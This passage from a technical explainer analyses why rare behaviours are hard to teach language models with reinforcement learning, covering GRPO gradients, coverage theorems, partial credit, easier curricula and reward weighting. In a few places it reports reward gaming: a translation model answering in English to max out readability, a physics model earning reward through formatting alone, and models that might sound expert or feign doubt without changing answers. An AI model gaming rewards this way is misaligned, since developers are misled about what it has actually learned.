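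Training can fail even when the behaviour is sampled many times. Clay and colleagues saw sparse-reward training fail when the base rate was about 0.5%, which would produce about 256 occurrences in the run above.

### How strong the push is

The expected gradient shows how much slower learning is from a low base rate. Treat the behaviour as a single yes-or-no choice with probability $p$, and let training adjust its log-odds, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A small increase in $\theta$ changes the log-probability of a rollout that shows the behaviour at a rate of $1-p$, and that of a rollout without it at a rate of $-p$. A policy-gradient method multiplies each rate by the rollout's reward and averages over rollouts. The bonus is $b$ with the behaviour and 0 without it, so the expected push on the log-odds is

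$$p\cdot b\,(1-p) \;+\; (1-p)\cdot 0\cdot(-p) \;=\; b\,p(1-p)$$

At $p=0.5$ the push is $0.25b$. At $p=0.0001$ it is about $0.0001b$, or 2,500 times weaker. The factor $p$ appears because the behaviour has to occur before the bonus can reward it. GRPO gives extra weight to lone successes, but this recovers only a little of the loss. In groups of eight, the expected push at $p=0.0001$ is still about 1,750 times weaker than at $p=0.5$.

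The weakness also lasts, because the push grows only as $p$ grows. If training followed the expected push smoothly, the time needed to go from a base rate $p_0$ to 50% would be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

This comes to 108 units of time from a base rate of 1% and 10,017 units from 0.01%. In the second case, training would spend 90% of that time getting from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the average bonus would barely change during that period. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Mei and colleagues with the same dependence. Even with exact gradients, a policy can keep strongly favouring an inferior action for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability.

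*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward has a small standard deviation under the model. This holds for PPO as well as for plain reward maximisation. A yes-or-no bonus of size $b$ for a behaviour with base rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is a hundredth of the bonus when the base rate is 0.01%. However, the theorem applies to the total reward, which may also include a reward for correctness. If the model solves a problem half the time, the total reward varies a lot and the gradient is large, but it reinforces correct answers rather than the rare behaviour.

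Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, does not solve this problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt that contributed almost nothing relative to the others still does.

### What theory says about the cost of finding the behaviour

All this assumes that the learner samples from its current model and follows the gradient. A cleverer algorithm might search more efficiently. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how much cleverness can achieve. The limit depends on *coverage*, the amount of probability that the model already gives to the responses that training should reinforce. They measure it with the coefficient

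$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimum under the KL penalty. A larger coefficient means worse coverage. For a behaviour that the optimum would raise from 1 in 10,000 to one half, it is 5,000.

Their theorem covers a simplified family of models in which every response has $d$ fixed features and training changes only the weights on them, somewhat like training the last layer of a network. The learner may sample from any model in the family, and sees a response's features only after sampling it. If rewards differ by at most 1, an algorithm that works on every such problem must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

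$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\mathrm{cov}}\right\}$$

In the proof, a single prompt has one good response, which the learner does not know. The learner can search through weights for a model that favours this response, which requires a number of samples exponential in $d$, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws.

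For a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the coverage term is well below the 51,200 rollouts in the example run, so the theorem does not rule out success. For 1 in a million, the term is 500,000, about ten times the size of the run. The theorem's reach is limited, however, because at $\beta = 0.01$ the model needs roughly 170,000 features before the first term in the minimum reaches even 5,000. The construction also gives the learner no hints about where the good response lies, whereas an expert explanation has near neighbours, such as a semi-formal explanation, that could earn part of a graded reward.

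Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs an amount of computation whose dependence on coverage matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. As the target gets rarer, the algorithm needs more samples but not more reward requests. A developer with an expensive judge could therefore spend less on judging, but would still have to pay to generate the responses.

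Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect coverage to a simpler procedure called Best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Their *coverage profile* is the share of a target distribution's responses that the model underweights by a factor of at least $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

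A small profile value is provably both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-$N$ to match the target distribution, up to constant factors in $N$. Suppose the target is the model's own responses, restricted to those that show the behaviour. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, each of those responses is 10,000 times as likely under the target as under the model. The profile is therefore 1 for every $N$ up to 10,000 and 0 for every larger $N$.

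*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) restates the formula for a sufficient number of samples. For a 95% chance of success here, that formula gives about 60,000 samples per prompt, while direct calculation gives 30,000. GRPO draws eight per prompt in the example run.

Best-of-$N$ does not train the model, whereas GRPO does. Chen and colleagues write that GRPO is also thought to need some form of coverage, but that this is less well understood. One reason is that, as Malladi and colleagues point out, a network can apply what it learns on one prompt to others. An average base rate of 0.01% might mean 1% on one prompt in a hundred and almost zero on the rest. Training could then establish the behaviour on those prompts and spread it to the others. The initial base rates still determine how much signal training gets before the behaviour starts to spread.

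The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* explains why pretrained models often have good coverage. If some model in the class matches the training data's distribution exactly and there are enough examples, next-token prediction yields a model that covers most of that distribution well. However, the model can still miss rare behaviours. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a single yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome has a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and the data contain 10,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that it never appears, and the best-fitting model then gives it probability zero. The coverage profile barely changes, because only 0.01% of the distribution is missing. In the same way, a model that covers all but 0.1% of its training distribution could completely miss a behaviour this rare.

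### How training can make the behaviour rarer

The base rate in the sampling table stays fixed until the bonus takes effect, but Huang and colleagues prove that training can lower the rate before then. They call this *coverage collapse*, and it can happen even to a behaviour that was common at the start.

Their proof uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. There is one prompt, each response has its own adjustable score, and the gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise. One response has a reward of 1, a second has $1-3\varepsilon$, and the rest have 0. A small bonus given only for correct answers would produce this pattern, with the expert solution earning the most, the plain solution slightly less, and wrong answers nothing. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the second-best 1/3, and splits the remaining 1/2 among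 the responses with zero reward.

Training cannot settle within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward without first making the best response very rare. This holds for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, any learning rate up to 0.2 and any strength of KL penalty towards the base model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the best response's probability has to fall from 1/6 to between about 1 in 390 and 1 in 8,100. The average reward rises throughout this phase. At a learning rate of 0.2, the theorem then implies at least 681 steps. If the reward gap between the two good responses is 0.0012 instead of 0.003, the minimum rises to about 106,000 steps.

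This happens because each response's score changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Huang and colleagues also ran a milder example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, in which the best response started at a probability of 1/16 and the second-best at 1/3. On the first step, the second-best response's score rises 3.7 times as fast as the best one's. The second-best response gains the probability that the zero-reward responses lose, and some of the best response's probability too. By the time the zero-reward responses are gone, the best response is rare, and learning depends only on the 0.2 difference between the top two rewards. In this example, REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

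The KL penalty fails to prevent this because it must be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty corrects the model only after most of the damage is done. Huang and colleagues propose regularly resetting the reference model to the latest version of the model in training, and keeping the model close to it between resets. The same example took 2,911 steps with resets every 100 steps, and 520 with resets every ten.

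The theorem implies that a model learning to be correct may unlearn the rare style in the process. The drop in abandoned approaches measured during the logic-puzzle training described earlier looks much like this. However, the theorem describes a worst case. It covers reward gaps only up to about 0.047, smaller than most of the bonuses in use, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation might shorten the final plateau.

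Resets also don't make the behaviour any less rare at the start. Huang and colleagues prove that, for models with fixed features and rewards linear in those features, the number of steps and samples needed by a version of PPO with resets is inversely proportional to the best response's initial probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 10,000.

### Larger groups, higher temperature and discarded groups

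Sampling more rollouts per prompt does not increase the expected number of occurrences if the total number of rollouts is fixed. If a behaviour has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 5.1 for both 800 groups of 64 rollouts and 6,400 groups of eight. If the total can grow, each group would need about 6,900 rollouts for half the groups to contain the behaviour, which is about 440,000 rollouts per step of 64 prompts.

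Moderately larger groups can even do harm. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group teaches correctness without containing a rare kind of correct response. If a rollout is correct with probability $\mu$, and is both correct and of the rare kind with probability $\tau$, a group of $N$ does this with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the group contains no rare correct response, and the other two remove groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. For example, a model might solve a problem 75% of the time, with one rollout in 10,000 both correct and expert.

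| Rollouts per group | Groups that teach correctness but contain no correct expert explanation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 89.9% |
| 32 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |

Responses in a small group often all receive the same reward, so the model isn't updated, while very large groups usually include the rare response. Practical group sizes lie in between, where training on nearly every group reinforces correct plain explanations and so lowers the probability of the correct expert ones that the group missed. In experiments by Plyusov and colleagues, models trained with groups of eight were more accurate on a single attempt than models trained with groups of two, but solved fewer problems at least once in 256 attempts.

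Their remedy multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-\text{share correct})^\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, a group with six correct answers out of eight keeps a quarter of its weight. This raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, with no extra rollouts. The remedy slows the loss of rare responses, but it can't reinforce a response that no group contains.

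Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, flattens the probabilities of the next token, so unlikely tokens become more likely. Suppose the expert style requires the model to pick the expert token over one alternative at two points, with a 1% chance each time. The base rate is then 0.01%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases each chance to 4.5% and the base rate to 0.2%, which is twenty times higher.

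The same change makes every other token less reliable. If the solution also depends on 100 tokens that the model gets right 99.9% of the time, again with one alternative each, the chance of getting them all right falls from 90% to 37%. With 1,000 such tokens, it falls from 37% to 0.005%, and correct expert solutions become rarer than before. A higher temperature might therefore be worth trying for short answers, but long derivations need something more selective. The steering that Zhang and colleagues use is meant to be selective because it pushes each rollout towards or away from one chosen behaviour by a set amount.

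Some training systems, such as DAPO, discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones until the batch is full. Filtering on the total reward would do little to reinforce the rare style, because in the example above about 90% of groups of eight would pass just because their responses differ in correctness. Filtering on the bonus would keep only groups that contain the behaviour, so the few examples would no longer be outnumbered by thousands of plain responses. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the system would have to generate about 10,000 rollouts for each group it kept, or 640,000 for a batch of 64 groups.

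*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* keeps groups whose rewards are all equal and changes how the advantage is calculated. Every success gets +1 and every failure gets −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so a group of eight failures still produces an update. For correctness rewards, the paper finds that getting a signal from equal-reward groups mattered more for learning than the expected size of the gradient. With a bonus for a rare behaviour of probability $p$, the expected push on the log-odds is $2p(1-p)$, which is still tiny when $p$ is tiny. If none of the eight explanations in a group showed the behaviour, the update would push all of them down, including the correct ones, without indicating what the model should write instead.

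## What happens when the base rate is varied and partial credit is given

If the argument so far is right, a model given a yes-or-no reward should learn a common behaviour quickly, a rare one slowly and an absent one not at all. Clay and colleagues tested this by varying how often a model recited the "box of chocolates" line from the film *Forrest Gump* before reinforcement learning began. A program can detect this line without error.

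### One movie quote at different base rates

Clay and colleagues prepared three versions of each of four small models. They left one unmodified. They fine-tuned another on movie quotes, a fifth of which were the target line, to raise the base rate. They fine-tuned the third with the objective reversed, which made the line less likely.

All versions then went through reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. A response containing the exact line earned 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and any other response earned 0. The table gives the share of 10,000 sampled responses that contained the line before and after this training.

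| Model | Raised: before | Raised: after | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Suppressed: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.00% |

The fairest comparisons are within one model, since the four models differ in more than their base rates. Qwen2-1.5B reached 92.5% from a base rate of 7.96%, but only 0.71% from a base rate of 0.31%. The largest model learned nothing unless fine-tuning had first taught it the line, so size did not compensate for a missing behaviour.

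Slow learning would explain the results for the unmodified models about as well as the strict threshold that Clay and colleagues see in them. After training, Qwen3-1.7B was 21 times as likely to produce the line as before. According to the formula for smooth training in the previous section, reaching 50% takes about six times as long from 0.48% as from 3.52%, and about ten times as long from 0.31%. Even Qwen2-7B needed roughly 40 steps before its reward began to climb. A longer run might have raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate much more, although the formula ignores other differences between the models.

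The zeros are harder to interpret. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 samples, its rate is probably below 0.03%, but it could be one in a hundred thousand or one in a trillion. More training might help in the first case and would be hopeless in the second.

### Partial credit for a near miss

Clay and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with a graded one based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If $D$ is the distance between the response and the line, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two, the reward is

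$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

The line has 68 characters. A response that leaves out only the word "gonna" and its space is six edits away, so it earns $1 - 6/68$, or about 0.91. A response of 680 characters that contains the whole line earns only 0.10, because reducing it to the line takes 612 deletions. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing shorter responses, and then by getting more of the words right, long before it produces the whole line.

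Partial credit helped both models that had learned slowly. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. But when the base rate was already high, partial credit led to fewer exact matches than the sparse reward. Clay and colleagues suspect that it gives too little incentive to produce the exact line, since a response that already receives a reward of 0.91 can gain little more.

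They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the original model. Their appendix does not support this for the quote. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, which started at 0.00%, stayed at 0% with the edit-distance reward, and so did all four suppressed models. The successes came from models that already produced the line about once in 200 or 300 responses, so there were occasional examples to reinforce.

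Edit distance may be a poor guide when a response is far from the target line. An unrelated English sentence of the right length shares many letters with that line, and matching a few more does not make the model much more likely to produce it.

### A competition problem marked in stages

Mathematics offers more meaningful partial steps than matching letters. Clay and colleagues chose one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

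$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. Both counts include $x=y=0$, so the correct answer is 117.

A 32-billion-parameter judge looked for five milestones in each attempt:

| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starting on a correct algebraic route | 0.05 |
| Finding how $x$ and $y$ are related | 0.05 |
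| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counting the solutions correctly in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the pair counted twice | 0.25 |

Later milestones earn more so that the model does not stop at the easy ones. Reaching all five earns a total of 0.6, as does the near-miss answer of 118. The correct answer earns 1. Attempts lose 0.3 for repeating the same steps and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer box.

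Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem and tested it on the same problem with 128 attempts.

| Version | Before training | After sparse reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The unmodified model improved only slightly without partial credit but nearly mastered the problem with it. Clay and colleagues also found that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike the one they had used for fine-tuning. However, the model already solved the problem in about one attempt in 25 before training, and the judge used milestones written for this one problem.

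With partial credit, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, which Clay and colleagues take as evidence that it relearned the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most that a wrong answer can earn, so the model may instead have settled on 118. In either case, once nearly every rollout earns 0.6, the graded reward becomes sparse at the last step, because only an answer that the model never gives would earn more.

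### A task the model never solved

Suppressing an answer is an artificial way to bring its rate down to zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not do in the first place. The prompt lists the links in a star-shaped network with ten branches of length ten, then names the centre and the end node of one branch. The model has to write out the path between them. The reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 for anything else.

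The model never found a correct path during training. Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods, including three designed to handle hard problems better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. Faulty code is unlikely to be the reason, because all four methods worked on a network with three branches of length three, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

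The same thing happens in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested give credit for individual steps without needing anyone to write milestones. VinePPO pauses at a point in a response, lets the model finish from there several times, and uses the share of correct endings as the value $V$ of that point. Each step then receives

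$$A_i = V(\text{after step } i) - V(\text{before step } i)$$

This reward has the same form as the potential-based rewards described earlier, with the chance of success as the potential. If one of three completions succeeds before a step and two of three succeed after it, the step receives a reward of one third. On the large network every completion failed, so both values were zero and the step received no reward, however sensible it was. Even if a good step had raised the true chance of success to 1%, all three completions would still have failed 97% of the time.

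The other method, Progress Rewards, lets a different model finish the response. Prakash and Buvanesh first used the best of four attempts by the original model, but this failed too. They then trained two helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the large networks. With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of steps received a nonzero reward, but the model's own success rate stayed at zero. Its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

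Prakash and Buvanesh believe the helpers were too different from the model being trained. A step earns credit if it makes the *helper* more likely to finish, but the model being trained may be unable to continue from that point. A very capable helper can also recover from bad steps, so those steps look as good as useful ones. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment covered only two helpers and did not vary how far they differed from the model.

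### Which easier tasks help

Adding smaller, easier networks to the training data worked where the more elaborate methods had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed them in equal proportions with the large networks, and kept the yes-or-no reward and the ordinary algorithm.

| Networks added to the large ones | What the model learned | Large networks solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | A search that carried over | Yes |
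| Two branches of length five | To try two branches and then answer | No |
| Five branches of length two | To look up the answer in the list of links | No |
| All three kinds | A search that carried over | Yes |

The helper models' results may explain why the first mixture worked. Prakash and Buvanesh had trained the 65% helper only on networks with five branches of length five, and it could solve most of the large ones. Training on the easier task had raised the base rate on the harder task from zero to 65%, so an ordinary reward had many successful attempts to reinforce.

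In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward still rose to about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A developer who watched only the average could easily have mistaken this for progress. Adding tasks at every available level of difficulty avoids having to guess which level will help, but the model must be able to solve some of the tasks at the start.

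*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with systems of arithmetic equations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 52.9% on problems of difficulty 15 when trained only on that difficulty, and 96.2% when trained on difficulties 1 to 15. Training on difficulties 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though none of the training problems were as hard as the test problems. In a separate comparison, easy examples still helped when the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems stayed the same. Very easy examples on their own did not help.

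Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a one-layer model that has to follow one of two chains of $n$ nodes to its end. A model that moves at random reaches the right end about half the time, so its rewards vary from the start. But if every training example begins far from the end, each step has almost no effect on where the model finishes. They prove that the model then stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with $n$. With enough examples that begin near the end, it learns within a time of order $n^2$. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, but it shows that differences in reward are not enough and must also depend on the steps that the model should learn.

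Adding easier tasks has hurt training on real mathematics problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained on 256 of them with and without 256 easier ones. With the easier problems included, the model improved faster at first but levelled off, solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Mixing in even easier problems made the result worse.

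Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving performance on tasks that already earn rewards, and this holds back progress on the rest. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning considerably. The effect of a closely related easy problem is less clear, because the paper reports a slight speed-up in the text but a slowdown in a figure caption. Starting the model off with the opening of a human solution did help.

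The difference between these results probably depends on how much the easy and hard tasks have in common. The same search solves every star network, whereas two competition problems may need different ideas. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this more directly with puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles required a program that recognises a given sequence of colours. Practice on other pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treat the tape as a binary number did not.

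A developer should therefore choose an easier task that requires the same method as the hard one, and graph accuracy on the hard task separately. *What Broke & Why* also recommends checking, before a run starts, whether rollouts for the same prompt earn different rewards.

### When partial credit leads to the target

Sun and colleagues also provide the best evidence that partial credit can teach a model something it has never been observed doing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the target puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with a yes-or-no reward changed nothing. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.

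At that point they switched back to the yes-or-no reward. The model still solved less than 1% of puzzles for about 450 more steps. Then its success rate rose sharply and ended close to 100%.

The warm-up only had to make complete solutions appear occasionally. Each training step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, 450 steps would produce about 35 complete solutions for the yes-or-no reward to reinforce. The same warm-up failed on a harder set of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed every test.

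Partial credit looks less useful on ordinary programming problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the same two rewards, partial credit and yes-or-no, across three models and two training algorithms. Partial credit sometimes sped up early learning, but it brought no consistent improvement by the end of training. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GRPO, single-attempt accuracy was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without it. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% without it. Of the 3,521 training problems, 45 were solved only with partial credit and 52 only with the yes-or-no reward.

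To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which no program in the group had passed every test. They applied a single small update based on partial credit and found that, on average, it barely increased the likelihood of a known correct solution.

One problem asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells in the original grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers grew too large. Another program was closer to a correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore reinforced an approach that was too slow to pass every test and discouraged one that was easier to fix. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors and found this kind of conflict in 57.4% of the 392 problems.

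Li and colleagues also tried a warm-up with partial credit followed by the yes-or-no reward, much as Sun and colleagues had done, but found no clear advantage. The training data may explain why the results differed. Sun and colleagues used one family of puzzles with a shared strategy, so a lucky solution to one could help with the others, whereas Li and colleagues used a broad mixture of problems, many of which the model could already solve.

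Scoring intermediate work better may help. *FLARE* (2026) trained a separate model to assess the work of coding agents and combined its graded scores with the final test result. Agents trained this way did better on all four benchmarks than agents rewarded only for passing, by 2.8 percentage points on one. *Physics-R1* (2026) reports the opposite for a five-part reward in physics. The model could earn parts of that reward through formatting without solving the problem, and the paper recommends a plain reward for correct answers.

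Partial credit therefore depends on three conditions. The model must already produce some of the partial steps. The scorer must recognise those steps in a failed attempt, which VinePPO could not do on the star networks. Getting better at the steps must also make full success more likely, which was often not the case when the reward counted passed tests.

### Partial credit for a style or for honesty

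A judge could give separate credit for each feature of expert style, such as formal notation or the omission of routine steps. Suppose four such features each appear in 10% of responses, independently of the others. All four would appear together in only 0.01% of responses, so about one in 1,250 groups of eight responses would receive a bonus for the complete style. If each feature earned a quarter of the bonus, about 97% of groups would contain at least one rewarded response. Early in training, the expected push towards each feature would be 250 times as strong as with a bonus for the complete style alone.

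The nearest test of such a scheme comes from a different task, rewriting search queries. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Experts explained what made about 100 rewrites good or bad, and the researchers turned these explanations into four criteria. An LLM judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers combined these scores with a measure of how well the search worked.

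With partial credit, rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a yes-or-no reward, so nearly seven times as many groups gave a usable signal. Results improved much less, by up to 6% on a measure of how often the top three search results contained what the user needed.

The calculation for expert style also assumes that the features appear separately, which may not be true of the samples. The 100-point scale used by Zhang and colleagues allowed ample partial credit, yet training with the style bonus raised the average on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, only from 26.3 to 30.6. The original scores lay in a narrow range, so a finer scale had little difference to measure, and the judge's inconsistencies can easily outweigh differences that small. If formal vocabulary is the only feature that varies, the model may learn to sound technical while still explaining every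 routine step.

Partial steps towards honesty are harder to define, because the final answer to a prompt with a misleading hint either follows the hint or does not. Zhang and colleagues gave no separate bonus for resisting the hint, since a correct answer already showed that the model had done so. A developer could add credit for questioning the hint or for working out the problem independently, but a model might learn to express doubt and then give the suggested answer anyway. Rewarding any answer that differs from the hint would be worse, because it would teach the model to contradict true hints too.

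Easier examples look more promising than partial credit. The developer could begin with hints that are obviously wrong, or with questions that the model answers confidently, and still reward only correct answers. But the model might learn to dismiss absurd hints and still believe plausible ones, much as the model trained on star networks learned to try only two branches. To prevent this, the training data would need some hints that the model can recognise as wrong only by solving the problem itself, on questions where it sometimes succeeds.

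## How the bonus is drowned out or magnified by the main reward

Even when the rollouts in a group differ in the wanted behaviour, the bonus may barely affect training. GRPO computes advantages from the sum of the bonus and the main reward, so the effect of the bonus depends on how much it varies within the group compared with the main reward.

### A small spread next to a large one

If correctness $x$ and the behaviour score $y$ are unrelated within a group, the variance of the total is

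$$\mathrm{Var}(x+\alpha y)=\mathrm{Var}(x)+\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Suppose half the rollouts are correct and the judge's behaviour scores have a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is then 0.5 for correctness and 0.03 for the behaviour score.

| Reward | Variance at $\alpha = 1$ | Share | Variance at $\alpha = 16.7$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
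| Correctness | 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Behaviour | 0.0009 | 0.4% | 0.25 | 50% |

At equal weight, a correct answer has an advantage about 2 higher than a wrong one, while scoring 3 points higher for expertise adds only 0.06, so the update depends almost entirely on correctness. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Here, that gives 0.998 for correctness and 0.06 for behaviour. The narrow range of scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have weakened their style bonus in the same way.

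A bonus that varies widely can instead drown out the main reward. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English and scored 0.99 for readability.

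### What a larger weight costs

A weight of 16.7 (0.5 divided by 0.03) makes the two rewards contribute equal variance, but it also amplifies the judge's noise. Suppose the judge's repeated scores for the same explanation have a standard deviation of 2 points. Noise then makes up four ninths of the variance in behaviour scores. Noise accounts for 0.16% of the total variance when the rewards have equal weight, and 22% when the bonus has a weight of 16.7.

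At the higher weight, six points of expertise are worth as much as a correct answer. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher total reward than a randomly chosen correct one about 8% of the time. When a correct rollout's behaviour score is more than 3 points below the group's average, it gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. This happens to about one correct rollout in six.

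Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, studied this problem in a model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. A valid proof earned +1 and an invalid one −1. Two further scores, for brevity and for avoiding repetition, also ran from −1 to +1. A long, repetitive but valid proof could total almost −1, and a short, varied but invalid one almost +1. A correct proof gets a negative advantage whenever its own total is below the group's average. Yan and colleagues argue that this happens only if the correct proofs as a whole average less than the group, but it also happens in the example above, where correct rollouts score well above average overall.

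When the success rate in a group is low, their fix makes the sign of the advantage depend only on correctness. They rescale the other scores to a number $s$, from 0 for the lowest in the group to 1 for the highest. A correct proof gets $s$ and a wrong one gets $-(1-s)$.

| Training | MathOlympiadBench: solved of 360 | Average tokens | PutnamBench: solved of 644 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 61 | 28,693 | 27 |
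| GRPO, all three rewards added | 59 | 14,906 | 24 |
| Sign set by correctness | 62 | 15,632 | 31 |

The repair kept nearly all of the reduction in length on MathOlympiadBench without losing correct proofs. The comparison is not exact, because hard problems made up 30% of the training data for the repaired version and 20% for the other two.

A fixed weight also becomes unsuitable as the spread of behaviour scores changes. If training succeeds and the spread grows from 3 points to 10, a bonus with a weight of 16.7 accounts for 92% of the variance in the total reward.

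### When every answer is correct

In a group where all the answers are correct, the main reward is constant and the bonus is the only source of variation. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive what happens next. Rollout $i$ earns $1+\alpha b_i$, where $b_i$ is its bonus score. If the scores have mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $s_b$, the total has mean $1+\alpha\bar b$ and standard deviation $\alpha s_b$, so the advantage is

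$$A_i=\frac{\alpha(b_i-\bar b)}{\alpha s_b+\epsilon}=\frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b+\epsilon/\alpha}$$

The usual constant in the denominator, $\epsilon$, is one millionth in their software. Unless the scores are almost identical, $\epsilon/\alpha$ is negligible and the weight $\alpha$ cancels.

Suppose the judge gives four correct explanations scores of 27, 26, 26 and 27. Their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, as in the algebra example, whether the bonus has a weight of 0.1 or 16.7. A one-point difference in score changes the advantage by 2, about a hundred times as much as in the mixed group at equal weight. Groups with only correct answers are common on easy problems. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are like this.

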